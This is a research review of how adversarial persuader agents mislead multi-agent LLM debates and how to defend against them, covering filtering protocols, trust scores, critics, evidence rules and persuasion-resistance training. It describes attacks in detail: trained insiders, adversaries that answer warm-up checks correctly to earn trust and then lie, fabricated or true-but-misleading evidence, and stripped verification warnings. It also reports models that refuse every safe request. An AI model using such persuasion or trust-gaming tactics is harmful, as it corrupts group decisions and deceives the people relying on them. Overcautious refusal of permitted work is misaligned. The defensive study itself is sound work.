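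SAC coped with three adversaries among seven agents, more than the classical limit allows. This is consistent with the theory, because SAC doesn't guarantee agreement, and an agent that can check a solution itself doesn't have to count votes.

SAC requires a well-connected network. For any two separate sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Seven agents that all read one another meet this condition for F = 3, because the smaller set has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside it. Discarding F messages per agent then can't split the group into isolated parts.

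Lee and colleagues also show that if an agent has at most F faulty neighbours, every message it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring message from a reliable agent. This guarantee covers only the receiver's scores, so a message it keeps can still be false. Suppose an agent rates its own answer 0.7, two honest peers 0.8 and 0.6, and the adversary 0.3. With F = 1, it discards the adversary's message. An adversary can't set its own score in SAC, but if it writes a more convincing argument and earns 0.9, the agent discards the honest message it rated 0.6 and gives the adversary's the most weight.

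Lee and colleagues didn't test whether weighting votes by trust limits a persuader, because their adversaries only repeated poor answers. They warn that an overconfident agent may give correct messages low scores and stay wrong. The scoring also requires extra model calls. Seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds of SAC, compared with 49 for an ordinary debate of the same length.

### The filters against a trained persuader

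Ju and colleagues tested all three filters against their insider, which had practised persuading a model of its listeners. They had to adapt each filter to debate. In their version of W-MSR, an agent ignores the dissenting neighbour whose answer has the least support. For CP-WBFT, the program calculates confidence from the probability that a model gives to its stated answer, so the insider can't raise its confidence score just by claiming to be certain. An agent then ignores every neighbour less confident than itself. SAC works much as Lee and colleagues designed it, with F = 1.

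The table shows the accuracy of the honest agents on the exam questions.

| Filter | Basis for ignoring a message | No insider | With the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | Few others give the same answer | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| SAC | The listener's model gives it a low score | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| CP-WBFT | The sender's model is unsure of its answer | 67.9% | 32.3% |

W-MSR recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost because of the insider, SAC about a quarter, and CP-WBFT about a sixth. None of them lowered accuracy much when there was no insider.

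W-MSR may have worked best because it doesn't judge arguments. If an honest agent's two honest peers agree, that agent never reads the insider's message, however convincing it is. The protection weakens if the honest agents start out divided, or once the insider has persuaded one of them and is no longer the only one giving its answer. The same rule would also filter out a single agent that had the right answer.

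SAC relies on the listeners' own model to recognise bad arguments. If the insider's messages sway that model during debate, they will probably also sway it when it scores them. The confidence filter should have had an advantage, because the program fixes the insider's answer in advance and the insider's model often gives that answer a low probability. But each agent ignores only neighbours less confident than itself, so the filter gives the least protection to agents that are unsure of their answers, which are probably the easiest to persuade.

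Ju and colleagues also tried the filters in their consensus game, where agents try to gather at the same position on a line. The table shows how often the honest agents succeeded.

| Filter | No insider | Random positions | Extreme positions | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 30.4% | 24.4% | 14.0% |
| W-MSR | Not measured | 66.1% | 36.5% | 23.3% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 13.8% |
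| SAC | 25.1% | 29.7% | 29.9% | 13.7% |

With W-MSR, groups facing an adversary that announced random positions agreed more often than unfiltered groups with no adversary. W-MSR was designed for this kind of attack, and discarding the highest and lowest positions may also help honest agents settle on a middle one. W-MSR helped much less against the trained insider. CP-WBFT made honest groups far better at agreeing, but that benefit disappeared when the insider joined. SAC made agreement less likely even without an insider, but the test was weak because the version used hid a rejected agent's message while still showing its position.

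These results are for adapted versions of the filters, so they don't contradict the original protocols' guarantees. They may also overstate how much the filters help, because Ju and colleagues trained the insider without any defence in place.

### Trust that an adversary can earn

An agent's past record might be a better guide than how confident or convincing it seems. Abedini and colleagues tested a defence in which the owner of the system occasionally includes questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answer it gives before reading anyone else's. In the simplest version, the agents first answer ten warm-up questions:

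> trust = (share of warm-up questions answered correctly)²

An agent's trust score is the square of the share of answers it gets right, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. Squaring widens the gap between good and bad agents. The program adds each sender's score to its messages, and listeners are instructed to treat trust as the main factor and follow the most trusted agents instead of a simple majority. Agents can't see their own scores or change anyone's.

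In a second version, called sparse trust, every agent starts with a trust score of 0.5 and the owner updates these scores on a random fifth of the questions. A third version combines the warm-up with these later checks.

Abedini and colleagues also tested an adaptive adversary, which answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts lying. They assumed the worst case, in which it knows which questions belong to the warm-up. The table shows how often honest agents whose first answer was correct ended with a wrong one.

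| Model | No trust scores | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive adversary | Warm-up and later checks, adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Trust scores worked well against an adversary that always lied. Abedini and colleagues say that the scores helped every model, but sparse trust raised the adversary's success rate from 10% to 16% with MiniMax-M2.5. The warm-up version helped all five models, as expected, because an adversary that answers every warm-up question wrong ends up with a trust score of zero.

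When the adversary behaved well during the warm-up, trust scores did far more harm than good. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without trust scores and the easiest to mislead when the adversary's score was inflated. Listeners had instructions to believe trusted agents, so a model that follows instructions closely will also believe a trusted agent that lies. Later checks reversed much of the harm, but the adversary still succeeded against three of the five models more often than it did without trust scores.

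Trust scores may also do little against an adversary at the hub of a star network, because the hub's influence in the Friedkin–Johnsen model doesn't depend on how much weight it receives relative to other agents. The scores in the experiment could still help if a leaf agent sees that the hub's score is low and keeps its own answer.

An adversary can also lie selectively. If it answers nine of the ten warm-up questions correctly, it earns a trust score of 0.81, higher than an honest agent that gets eight right. If it then lies only about the few decisions it cares about, random checks on a fifth of the questions may never catch it. Abedini and colleagues mention, but didn't test, attacks on specific decisions that the warm-up doesn't cover. They suggest that agents might have to estimate how stubborn their peers are and adjust their trust accordingly. The defence also depends on an owner knowing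 the right answers to some questions, and on those questions resembling the ones the adversary wants to influence.

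## Whether critics, evidence rules and outside checks stop false claims

A group can also examine its members' claims instead of deciding whose messages to trust. A critic is an agent that looks for mistakes in the others' arguments. An evidence rule requires agents to support each claim, for example with a calculation or a quoted document. An outside check compares the claim with something the persuader can't write, such as a program's output or a source that another agent finds independently.

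In the earlier debate, an insider convinced three agents of a wrong solution to an equation. A critic would read the insider's argument and might be convinced too. An evidence rule would make the insider show its working, but the insider could invent it. A program that substitutes the solution into the equation would find the mistake, whatever the insider writes.

### Challengers and inspectors

Few published debate systems have an agent that checks facts or tests results. Motger and colleagues found such a verifier in 6.0% of the work they reviewed, and a judge that makes the final decision in 38.4%.

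Huang and colleagues, who put faulty agents into existing teams, tested two kinds of critic. The challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions that lets the agent question what it receives. The inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any mistakes it finds. The table shows how a GPT-3.5 programming team of an analyst, a coder and a tester scored on 164 problems.

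| Fault | No critic | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder told to make subtle mistakes | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Program inserts mistakes | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both critics, the team recovered nearly all the performance it had lost to the faulty coder:

> (75.0 − 43.3) ÷ (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

When there was no fault, the challenger lowered the score by 1.6 points. That is two or three problems, so it could be chance.

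These results show that a team is often able to find a mistake but has not been told to look for one. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the coder was trying to make mistakes that were hard to notice, not to win an argument with a critic. The inspector would also be a useful target for an adversary, because it can rewrite every message in the team.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a system that gives a critic more power than this. One model commits to an answer, a sceptical verifier questions the reasoning behind it, and the verifier's verdict determines whether the system reports the answer or abstains. Abstaining prevents some wrong answers, but it would also suit an adversary that only wants to stop the group from answering.

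Wrong objections can also stay in a group's memory after the discussion ends. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a group of agents that searched for proofs of unsolved mathematical problems and saved its critics' objections to guide later attempts. Some objections were wrong, and there was no known solution to check them against. The agents had therefore stored false claims in their own memory without an adversary's involvement.

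### When the critic hears the persuader

A critic has to read a persuader's argument to examine it, and in a debate the persuader can reply. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge matters such as whether a text was toxic or written by an AI. Another model then spent up to ten turns arguing for the opposite verdict, adapting its messages to the judge's replies.

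Averaged over the nine judges, this adaptive persuader changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. A fixed message containing the false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge changed between 19% and 71% when the program repeated it for ten turns. The fixed message changed more verdicts in the first turn, about 27% compared with about 20%, but its effect levelled off after about four turns while the adaptive persuader's kept growing. A critic that receives only one or two messages from each agent should therefore be safer than one that takes part in a long argument.

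The rates would probably be lower for ordinary material, because the researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure. They also report that most of the changes moved verdicts away from the truth. This could happen even if false arguments were no more persuasive than true ones, because the persuader always opposed the judge's first verdict. A judge that is right 80% of the time would then lose more correct verdicts than it gained even if it switched verdicts at random.

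Asking a critic the same question twice is a poor test of whether it will keep its verdict under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge when researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to it, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine models before anyone argued with them was a better warning sign. A group could use this disagreement to decide which claims to send for an outside check.

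### Shared blind spots

Even a critic that never hears the persuader may miss a mistake made by an agent running on the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models checked their own wrong answers and one another's, without knowing which were their own. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

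Using a different model helps only up to a point. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how far the defects found in two reviews coincide:

> overlap = defects that both reviews found ÷ defects that at least one review found

The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models. A second review therefore finds new defects even if the same model writes it, and changing the model adds somewhat more. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike among larger and more accurate models, so a pair of the best available models may share more blind spots than a pair of weaker ones.

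A critic can also repeat another agent's mistake by accepting its description of the problem. Elasky and colleagues found that in 85–100% of the reviews they examined where a critic had endorsed a wrong solution, the critic had checked it against the proposer's account of the task instead of the original task. On a visual puzzle, for example, a critic might confirm that a grid follows the proposer's rule without checking whether the rule is right. Instructing the critic to solve the problem before reading the proposal might prevent some of these errors.

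Better persuaders will probably be harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them, and found that the checkers caught weak models' errors more easily than those of more capable models. Weak models tended to make more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) detects malicious agents from their models' internal activations, without reading their messages. The method scored 0.93–0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, but it needs access to the internals of every model.

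### Evidence that the persuader writes

Requiring evidence for claims may not be stricter than asking a critic for its opinion, because the persuader usually supplies the evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to fabricated evidence.

Their test, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. Some contradict known facts, some mix accurate and invented details, and some distort the original only slightly. One model drafted evidence for each claim, such as supposed expert statements or leaked reports. A second pointed out anything that conflicted with common knowledge, and a third rewrote it. Seven models, counting one twice because it ran with and without reasoning, then rated how far they believed the claim, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings:

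| False claim | No evidence | First draft of evidence | After one revision | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Partly accurate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Subtly distorted | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The models rejected the claims when they were presented without evidence, and the first drafts of the evidence hardly changed that. The revised evidence raised belief ratings by 93.0% on average, nearly doubling them. The average rating for obvious falsehoods stayed just below the midpoint of the scale.

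The evidence also changed the models' advice. GPT-5 changed 29% of its 800 suggestions on questions such as whether to get vaccinated, often from cautious to riskier advice. Asking for more than one piece of evidence would be a weak safeguard, because a single revised piece raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%, and an adversary can easily write several. Reasoning at length didn't help either. On the subtly distorted claims, Qwen-turbo's average rating was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without.

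The models could not look anything up, and human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so a careful reader in the same position might have believed it too. The experiment therefore shows what an evidence rule achieves when nobody checks where the evidence came from.

Wan and colleagues propose judging the purpose of evidence instead of its truth. Their defence, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has an analyst model read each piece of evidence first and add a description of how it may be intended to mislead. How well this worked depended heavily on the analyst. GPT-5's belief in subtly distorted claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, but only to 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B. Without any evidence, it was 1.94. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, so it may have recognised the purpose more easily.

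It is also unclear whether the analyst can tell fabricated evidence from genuine evidence. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting the claim, but genuine evidence also supports its claim. Their main results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the warnings would also make a model doubt good evidence.

### When the evidence is true

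Checking every statement for truth would expose fabricated evidence, but it wouldn't stop a persuader that misleads with true statements. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements on 18 models, which answered questions about medical abstracts and decided whether code contained a security flaw.

An attacking model identified the unstated step that connected the evidence to the right answer, then wrote a sentence, based on the source, that made this step seem less reliable. In one case, the code had a flaw that let hackers insert their own web content. The attacking model added a sentence saying that a different operation in the code stayed within its allotted memory. This was true but irrelevant to the flaw. The target model still changed its verdict to "safe" and reported 98% confidence.

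The attacker could try up to ten sentences on each question, one at a time. At least one sentence overturned the right answer in 54.9% of cases with commercial models and 80.0% with open ones. When the attacker had to choose a single sentence without seeing the model's response, it succeeded 26.8% of the time with GPT-5.6 Terra on the medical questions and 20.5% on the code.

The figure for open models exaggerates the problem. Half of the code samples in the code task were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the open models averaged only 54.4%. Many of their right answers were probably guesses, which are easy to overturn. On the medical questions, where the open models did better, these sentences succeeded 66.8% of the time, closer to the 57.8% for commercial models. The wording still mattered. In a smaller test with three tries per question, these sentences overturned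 answers 22.0 percentage points more often than similar sentences about an unimportant step, and 26.5 points more often than neutral restatements of the evidence.

A fact-checker would have let most of the successful sentences through. GPT-5.6 Luna compared them with the original source and found fabricated facts in only 11.9% of the medical sentences and 4.2% of those about code. Luna had also written the sentences, so another model might have flagged more.

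Hu and colleagues set up three-agent teams so that half began with a wrong majority, and every agent could read the added sentence. Debate raised the overall error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%. Of the teams that started out right, 23.7% ended up wrong, while only 4.7% of those that started out wrong ended up right. The agents brought different opinions to the debate, but the attacker had already tampered with all their evidence.

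A critic therefore has to check both whether a statement is true and whether it justifies changing the answer. For the code, it has to check whether the original flaw is still there.

### Claims that lose their warning

If a group marks the claims it hasn't confirmed, the mark helps only if it reaches the agent that acts on the claim. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when the mark is lost. Hu asked 11 models to approve or refuse a risky action, such as giving a contractor access to company data. A note stated that the action was authorised, either with or without a warning that nobody had verified this.

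Removing the warning raised approval from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 99% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The warning had no effect on other models. Mistral-7B, for example, approved every request with or without it.

The warning often disappears without any adversary. Models that summarised the notes dropped it in 10–13% of cases, and models that shortened them for storage in memory dropped it in 36–90%. Hu then passed 40 risky and 16 safe requests through a summariser and a memory before a third model decided on them:

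| Deciding model | Risky requests approved: warning kept → after summary and memory | Safe requests refused: warning kept → after summary and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 81% | 57% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 67% | 47% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 57% | 100% → 0% |

The warning made these models more cautious, but not more discerning. With it, Qwen2.5-14B refused everything, including all the safe requests.

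Hu also tested a more capable summariser, which kept some form of the warning 98% of the time, but the two models tested with it still approved 43–48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorisation as a fact and put the caveat at the end. Instructing the deciding model to accept only verified authorisation worked with two of the Qwen models, backfired with a smaller one, and made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many legitimate requests. Naming the source of the claim was less effective than calling it unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of requests when the note described the claim as "requester-reported", compared with 16% when it said "unverified".

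Hu concludes that a system should store the status of a claim as separate data attached to it, not as words that each agent can rewrite. Take the earlier example of an agent that falsely reports that a company has moved its sales data. The record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sales data is on the new server |
| Source | Message 14, from the planning agent |
| Evidence | None |
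| Status | Unverified |
| Check | Search both servers for the sales tables |

Agents can reword the claim, but only the program that runs the check can change its status. Before the team imports any data, the system reads the status and searches both servers. If the tables are still on the old server, it marks the claim as false and finds all the work that relied on message 14. If three agents have repeated the claim by then, their records all list message 14 as the source, so nobody mistakes the agents for three independent sources.

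Hu didn't build or test such a system. It would also leave a gap, because the status "verified" would apply only to the claim itself. A true but misleading statement would correctly receive that status and could still lead agents to false conclusions.

### Checks that the persuader can't write

In the server example, the search works because its result doesn't depend on what any agent writes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains when such a check gives a guarantee. Suppose a model claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then picks requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If a speaker's sessions overlap, the check of that requirement fails however well the model argues.

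If the list has J requirements and at least one is broken, then for each check:

> chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − 1/J

The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c, the limit becomes:

> chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c/J

She accepts the schedule only after enough passes in a row. With 20 requirements and no mistakes, she needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. Checking all 20 once would be better. Random checks are more useful when the list is too long to finish and a false claim would break many requirements. If it would break at least a quarter of them, 11 checks are enough, however long the list is. The guarantee fails if the model can influence the list or the records.

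The same condition applies to code. Most teams that Huang and colleagues tested handled syntax errors better than logic errors, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. Syntax errors hardly affected the programming team in the first table, because it ran its code through a compiler. A compiler can't check whether a program does the right job, so the team also needs tests. If the adversary writes the tests or the specification, the tests are no longer an outside check.

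An agent can check claims about the world by searching for its own sources. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection*, gave GPT-4o a web search, a list of ratings for 2,847 sources and a program for calculations. Its accuracy at telling real news from fake rose from 85.1% to 89.7%. Removing the search lowered accuracy the most, to 86.1%, compared with 87.3% without the ratings and 89.2% without the calculations. The articles came from a well-known public collection, so the search may sometimes have found published verdicts on them. A new lie in a private discussion would be harder to look up.

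The persuader may also influence the search for evidence. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports that rewording a claim persuasively made it harder for a fact-checking system to find relevant evidence, and made its verdicts worse even when the researchers supplied the right evidence. The main system used RoBERTa, a small classifier much older than today's models, and newer models might resist better. Still, searching with the group's original question seems safer than using the persuader's wording of it.

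### What checking costs

Claims are easiest to check in arithmetic and programming, where a computer can often settle a dispute in seconds. In medicine, an agent can quickly confirm that a study contains a sentence, but it may need an expert to decide whether that sentence should change a diagnosis. Agents cannot confirm a forecast until the event happens, but they can verify the figures behind it. Huang and colleagues found that agents often overlooked mistakes in tasks such as translation, which lack a strict standard of correctness.

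When Hu, Sun and colleagues had a model look for the sentence they had added, the model seldom found it. It also raised false alarms on 25.6% of untouched medical texts, but on only 2.2% of untouched code.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured the trade-off between detecting arguments that leave out an important step and wrongly flagging sound ones. With a general prompt, models noticed 31% of the omissions and flagged 20% of the sound arguments. A prompt that listed the types of error raised detection to 79% and left false alarms at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

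Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments leave out an important step. The second prompt would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag 180 of the 900 sound arguments. The third would catch 90 and wrongly flag 450. That is 11 more flawed arguments caught, but also 270 more false alarms. The extra false alarms matter little if a program can check each one, but a great deal if a doctor has to.

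## Whether agents can be trained to reject bad arguments and accept good ones

Agents make many claims that no program or record can settle, so a group also depends on how its members respond to arguments. Developers can try to improve those responses through instructions or further training. But an agent that never changes its answer rejects corrections as well as lies, and corrections are the main reason to let agents talk to one another.

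### Two rates instead of one

Resistance is the share of questions on which an agent keeps a right answer when others push a wrong one. Receptivity is the share on which it adopts the right answer from others after starting with a wrong one:

> resistance = right answers kept ÷ right answers that others challenged

> receptivity = wrong answers corrected ÷ wrong answers that others tried to correct

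Suppose that others contradict every first answer an agent gives. They push a wrong answer if the agent was right, and offer the right one if it was wrong. Then:

> accuracy afterwards = first accuracy × resistance + (1 − first accuracy) × receptivity

Take two agents that are each right 60% of the time alone and have a resistance of 80%. One has a receptivity of 70% and the other 20%:

> 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

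> 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

A test of resistance alone would give these agents the same score. But if three agents of the same kind vote and their errors are independent, the majority is correct 85.5% of the time for receptive agents and 59.0% for unreceptive ones. Without discussion, the majority would be correct 64.8% of the time for either kind.

### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to improve both rates in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies. The persuader's replies appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, while the listener wrote one reply when told to be accepting and another when told to resist. Each reply started its own branch, producing a tree of possible conversations.

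The program then scored every reply by its own answer and by what it led to:

> score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of the replies directly after it

Suppose a reply objects to a wrong answer without giving another, and two correct replies follow. The objection scores 0 + 2 = 2. An alternative reply that accepts the wrong answer, with no correct replies after it, scores 0.

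The researchers used these scores for preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two replies to the same message. Half of the examples taught resistance and half taught acceptance. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind. The table shows accuracy on new conversations, first when the other speaker pushed a wrong answer and then when it offered a correction.

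| Model | Untrained | Trained only to accept | Trained only to resist | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3% / 65.6% | 20.9% / 62.6% | 64.7% / 22.4% | 53.0% / 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% / 59.2% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 61.7% / 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.5% / 61.5% | 41.7% / 66.2% | 50.7% / 13.7% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Training only to resist persuasion made all three models much worse at accepting corrections. Balanced training, which teaches models both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones, raised resistance by 26 to 35 points. It made only Mistral less receptive to corrections, and that drop was similar to the variation between training runs. The largest model improved on both measures, although smaller models had written its training conversations.

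The trained models may not have learned to judge arguments, however. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama would switch answers, using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the messages sounded made no significant difference. Training had apparently taught the model to pick whichever answer it considered more probable. That helps when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to its first answer, but an adversary could still choose a wrong answer that the other models rate as probable.

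The researchers also paired the 70-billion-parameter model with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. When neither had balanced training, accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the stronger model answered first, because it was then also the first to read its partner's answer and reconsider. Giving the stronger model balanced training raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and made the order matter much less. On common-sense questions, which the training did not include, the gap between orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8. A model trained only to resist made a poor partner, because it kept disagreeing and sometimes refused to answer. None of these teams contained an adversary, so the results show how training helps against unintentional errors.

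### Training with DuET-PD

Tan and colleagues applied a similar method to Llama-3.1-8B, using conversations from their DuET-PD test. GPT-4o-mini wrote a refutation of each misleading message and an acceptance of each correct one. The researchers used preference training to make the model favour these replies over its own, and then favour the right answer when the program repeated the question. They trained another version only on refutations. They also prompted the untrained model to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong.

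These are the resistance and receptivity of each version after three messages, on questions that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Version | Exam: resistance | Exam: receptivity | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 98.7% | 5.8% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 5.2% | 98.6% | 19.0% | 87.3% |
| Trained only to resist | 93.4% | 14.4% | 99.3% | 1.2% |
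| Trained on both | 26.5% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training raised resistance on the safety questions by 80 points and barely reduced receptivity, but the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers on the exam questions. This may be because the right answer to a safety question is always the safe option, so the model could learn to prefer safe options without weighing any arguments. Before anyone tried to persuade it, the trained model was more accurate on the safety questions (89.0%, up from 72.0%) but not on the exam (still about 37%), which supports this explanation.

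The best version depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. If others contradicted every first answer, the balanced version would score 66% on the exam by the formula above, and the version trained only to resist would score 43%. On the safety questions, the version trained only to resist would do better, scoring 90% to the balanced version's 84%, because an agent that is nearly always right loses little by ignoring corrections.

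### Six methods and one line

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. The earlier experiments with warnings had mixed results, and most didn't test whether the warned agents also rejected good advice.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how well 23 open models resist wrong answers from peers and accept correct ones. Each model answered a question alone, then read the answers of four scripted peers, which were all the same. The peers gave a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if the model had been wrong. The questions came from a general exam (MMLU), a test of hard science (GPQA) and a test of factual recall (SimpleQA).

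The researchers tried six methods of reducing conformity, four of them from earlier work. Five required the model to answer immediately, and the sixth let it reason first. The table lists the average change in resistance first and in receptivity second, both in percentage points.

| Method | General exam | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
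| Focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Change the answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

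Hussain and Nielbo then plotted average resistance against average receptivity and fitted a straight line through six points, which were the five immediate-answer methods and the models with no method applied. Their averages for the general exam give this line, with both rates in per cent:

> resistance ≈ 104.1 − 0.484 × receptivity

Each additional point of resistance therefore comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in resistance between the six data points on the general exam, 80% on hard science and 90% on factual recall. Six data points are few, but the pattern also appears within individual models. The slope was negative for 22 of the 23 models on the general exam and for all 23 on the other two tests.

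The researchers hoped that telling agents to change an answer only for a specific reason would improve both rates, but like the other instructions, it improved one at the expense of the other. They argue that a correct peer and a mistaken one look identical when each just states an answer, so an instruction to stand firm applies equally to both.

A persuader gives reasons that a listener can examine, but the models were sometimes swayed by poor ones. When peers who were wrong added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", a claim that doesn't address the question, conformity on the general exam rose slightly on average, from 22.8% to 24.9%. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared sharing only peers' answers with sharing their full reasoning as well. It reports that agents adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones when a correct peer was available. Yet the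 majority vote was 77.35% accurate in both conditions, even though sharing the reasoning used 57% more text.

Giving up some receptivity can still be worthwhile when the models are usually right to begin with. They were right about 75% of the time on the general exam. By the earlier formula, telling them to reconsider the question would add 5.9 points of accuracy there through greater resistance and lose 3.8 through reduced receptivity. On hard science, where they were right only 37% of the time, the same instruction would gain 3.1 points and lose 10.1.

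The line also does not hold for every agent. Balanced training improved both rates in the largest model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested, and the cautious prompt improved both on Tan and colleagues' safety questions. Hussain and Nielbo argue that an agent needs new information to escape the trade-off, but the balanced training results suggest that making better use of what the model already knows can sometimes be enough.

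### What independent reasoning adds

Reasoning before answering gives an agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers. To see where this helps, Hussain and Nielbo divided the general exam into 20 subjects whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

| Subjects | Resistance: immediate answer → reasoning | Receptivity: immediate answer → reasoning |
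|---|---|---|
| Answers the model can work out | 70.7% → 77.9% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| Answers the model must recall | 76.3% → 77.1% | 57.9% → 56.7% |

Both rates rose on subjects where a model could work out the answer, and neither changed much on the others. The researchers divided the subjects this way after noticing the pattern, so the result is weaker evidence. However, a second rater who knew only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

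Reasoning didn't remove the trade-off on the hard science questions, although models could in principle work out many of the answers. They often failed to, and an agent whose own derivation is wrong has no sound basis for judging its peers.

The gain in receptivity may also have little to do with accepting advice. Hussain and Nielbo didn't test reasoning without peers, so some models may have used the reasoning to solve, on their own, questions they had got wrong when they answered immediately. A group benefits either way, but solving a question alone doesn't show that an agent has become better at recognising a correct answer from someone else.

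The models also saw their peers' answers before they began reasoning, which could have influenced them. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents work through a problem before they see any other answers, at least in arithmetic, programming and formal proofs. For recall questions, they expect a search or another tool to provide the missing evidence, but they haven't tested this.

### Adversarial training against the insider

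The strongest reported protection against a trained persuader comes from Ju and colleagues, who trained the listeners on debates that their own insider had attacked. For each point in these debates where an honest agent had to reply, they had the listeners' model write at least four replies. They labelled a reply as consistent if it gave the answer that the agent had given at the same point in a debate without the insider. They then used preference training on about 5,700 pairs to teach the listeners to favour consistent replies over ones that the insider had swayed.

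The table shows the accuracy of the honest agents on exam questions.

| Honest agents | No attack | Insider | Persuader from Bozdag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| Trained against the insider | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

The training examples came from an earlier version of the insider and didn't include the other persuader, so the agents hadn't just memorised one opponent's messages. Training even protected the agent whose prompt described it as extremely suggestible. Average accuracy exceeded two-thirds, which would have been impossible if that agent had always ended up wrong.

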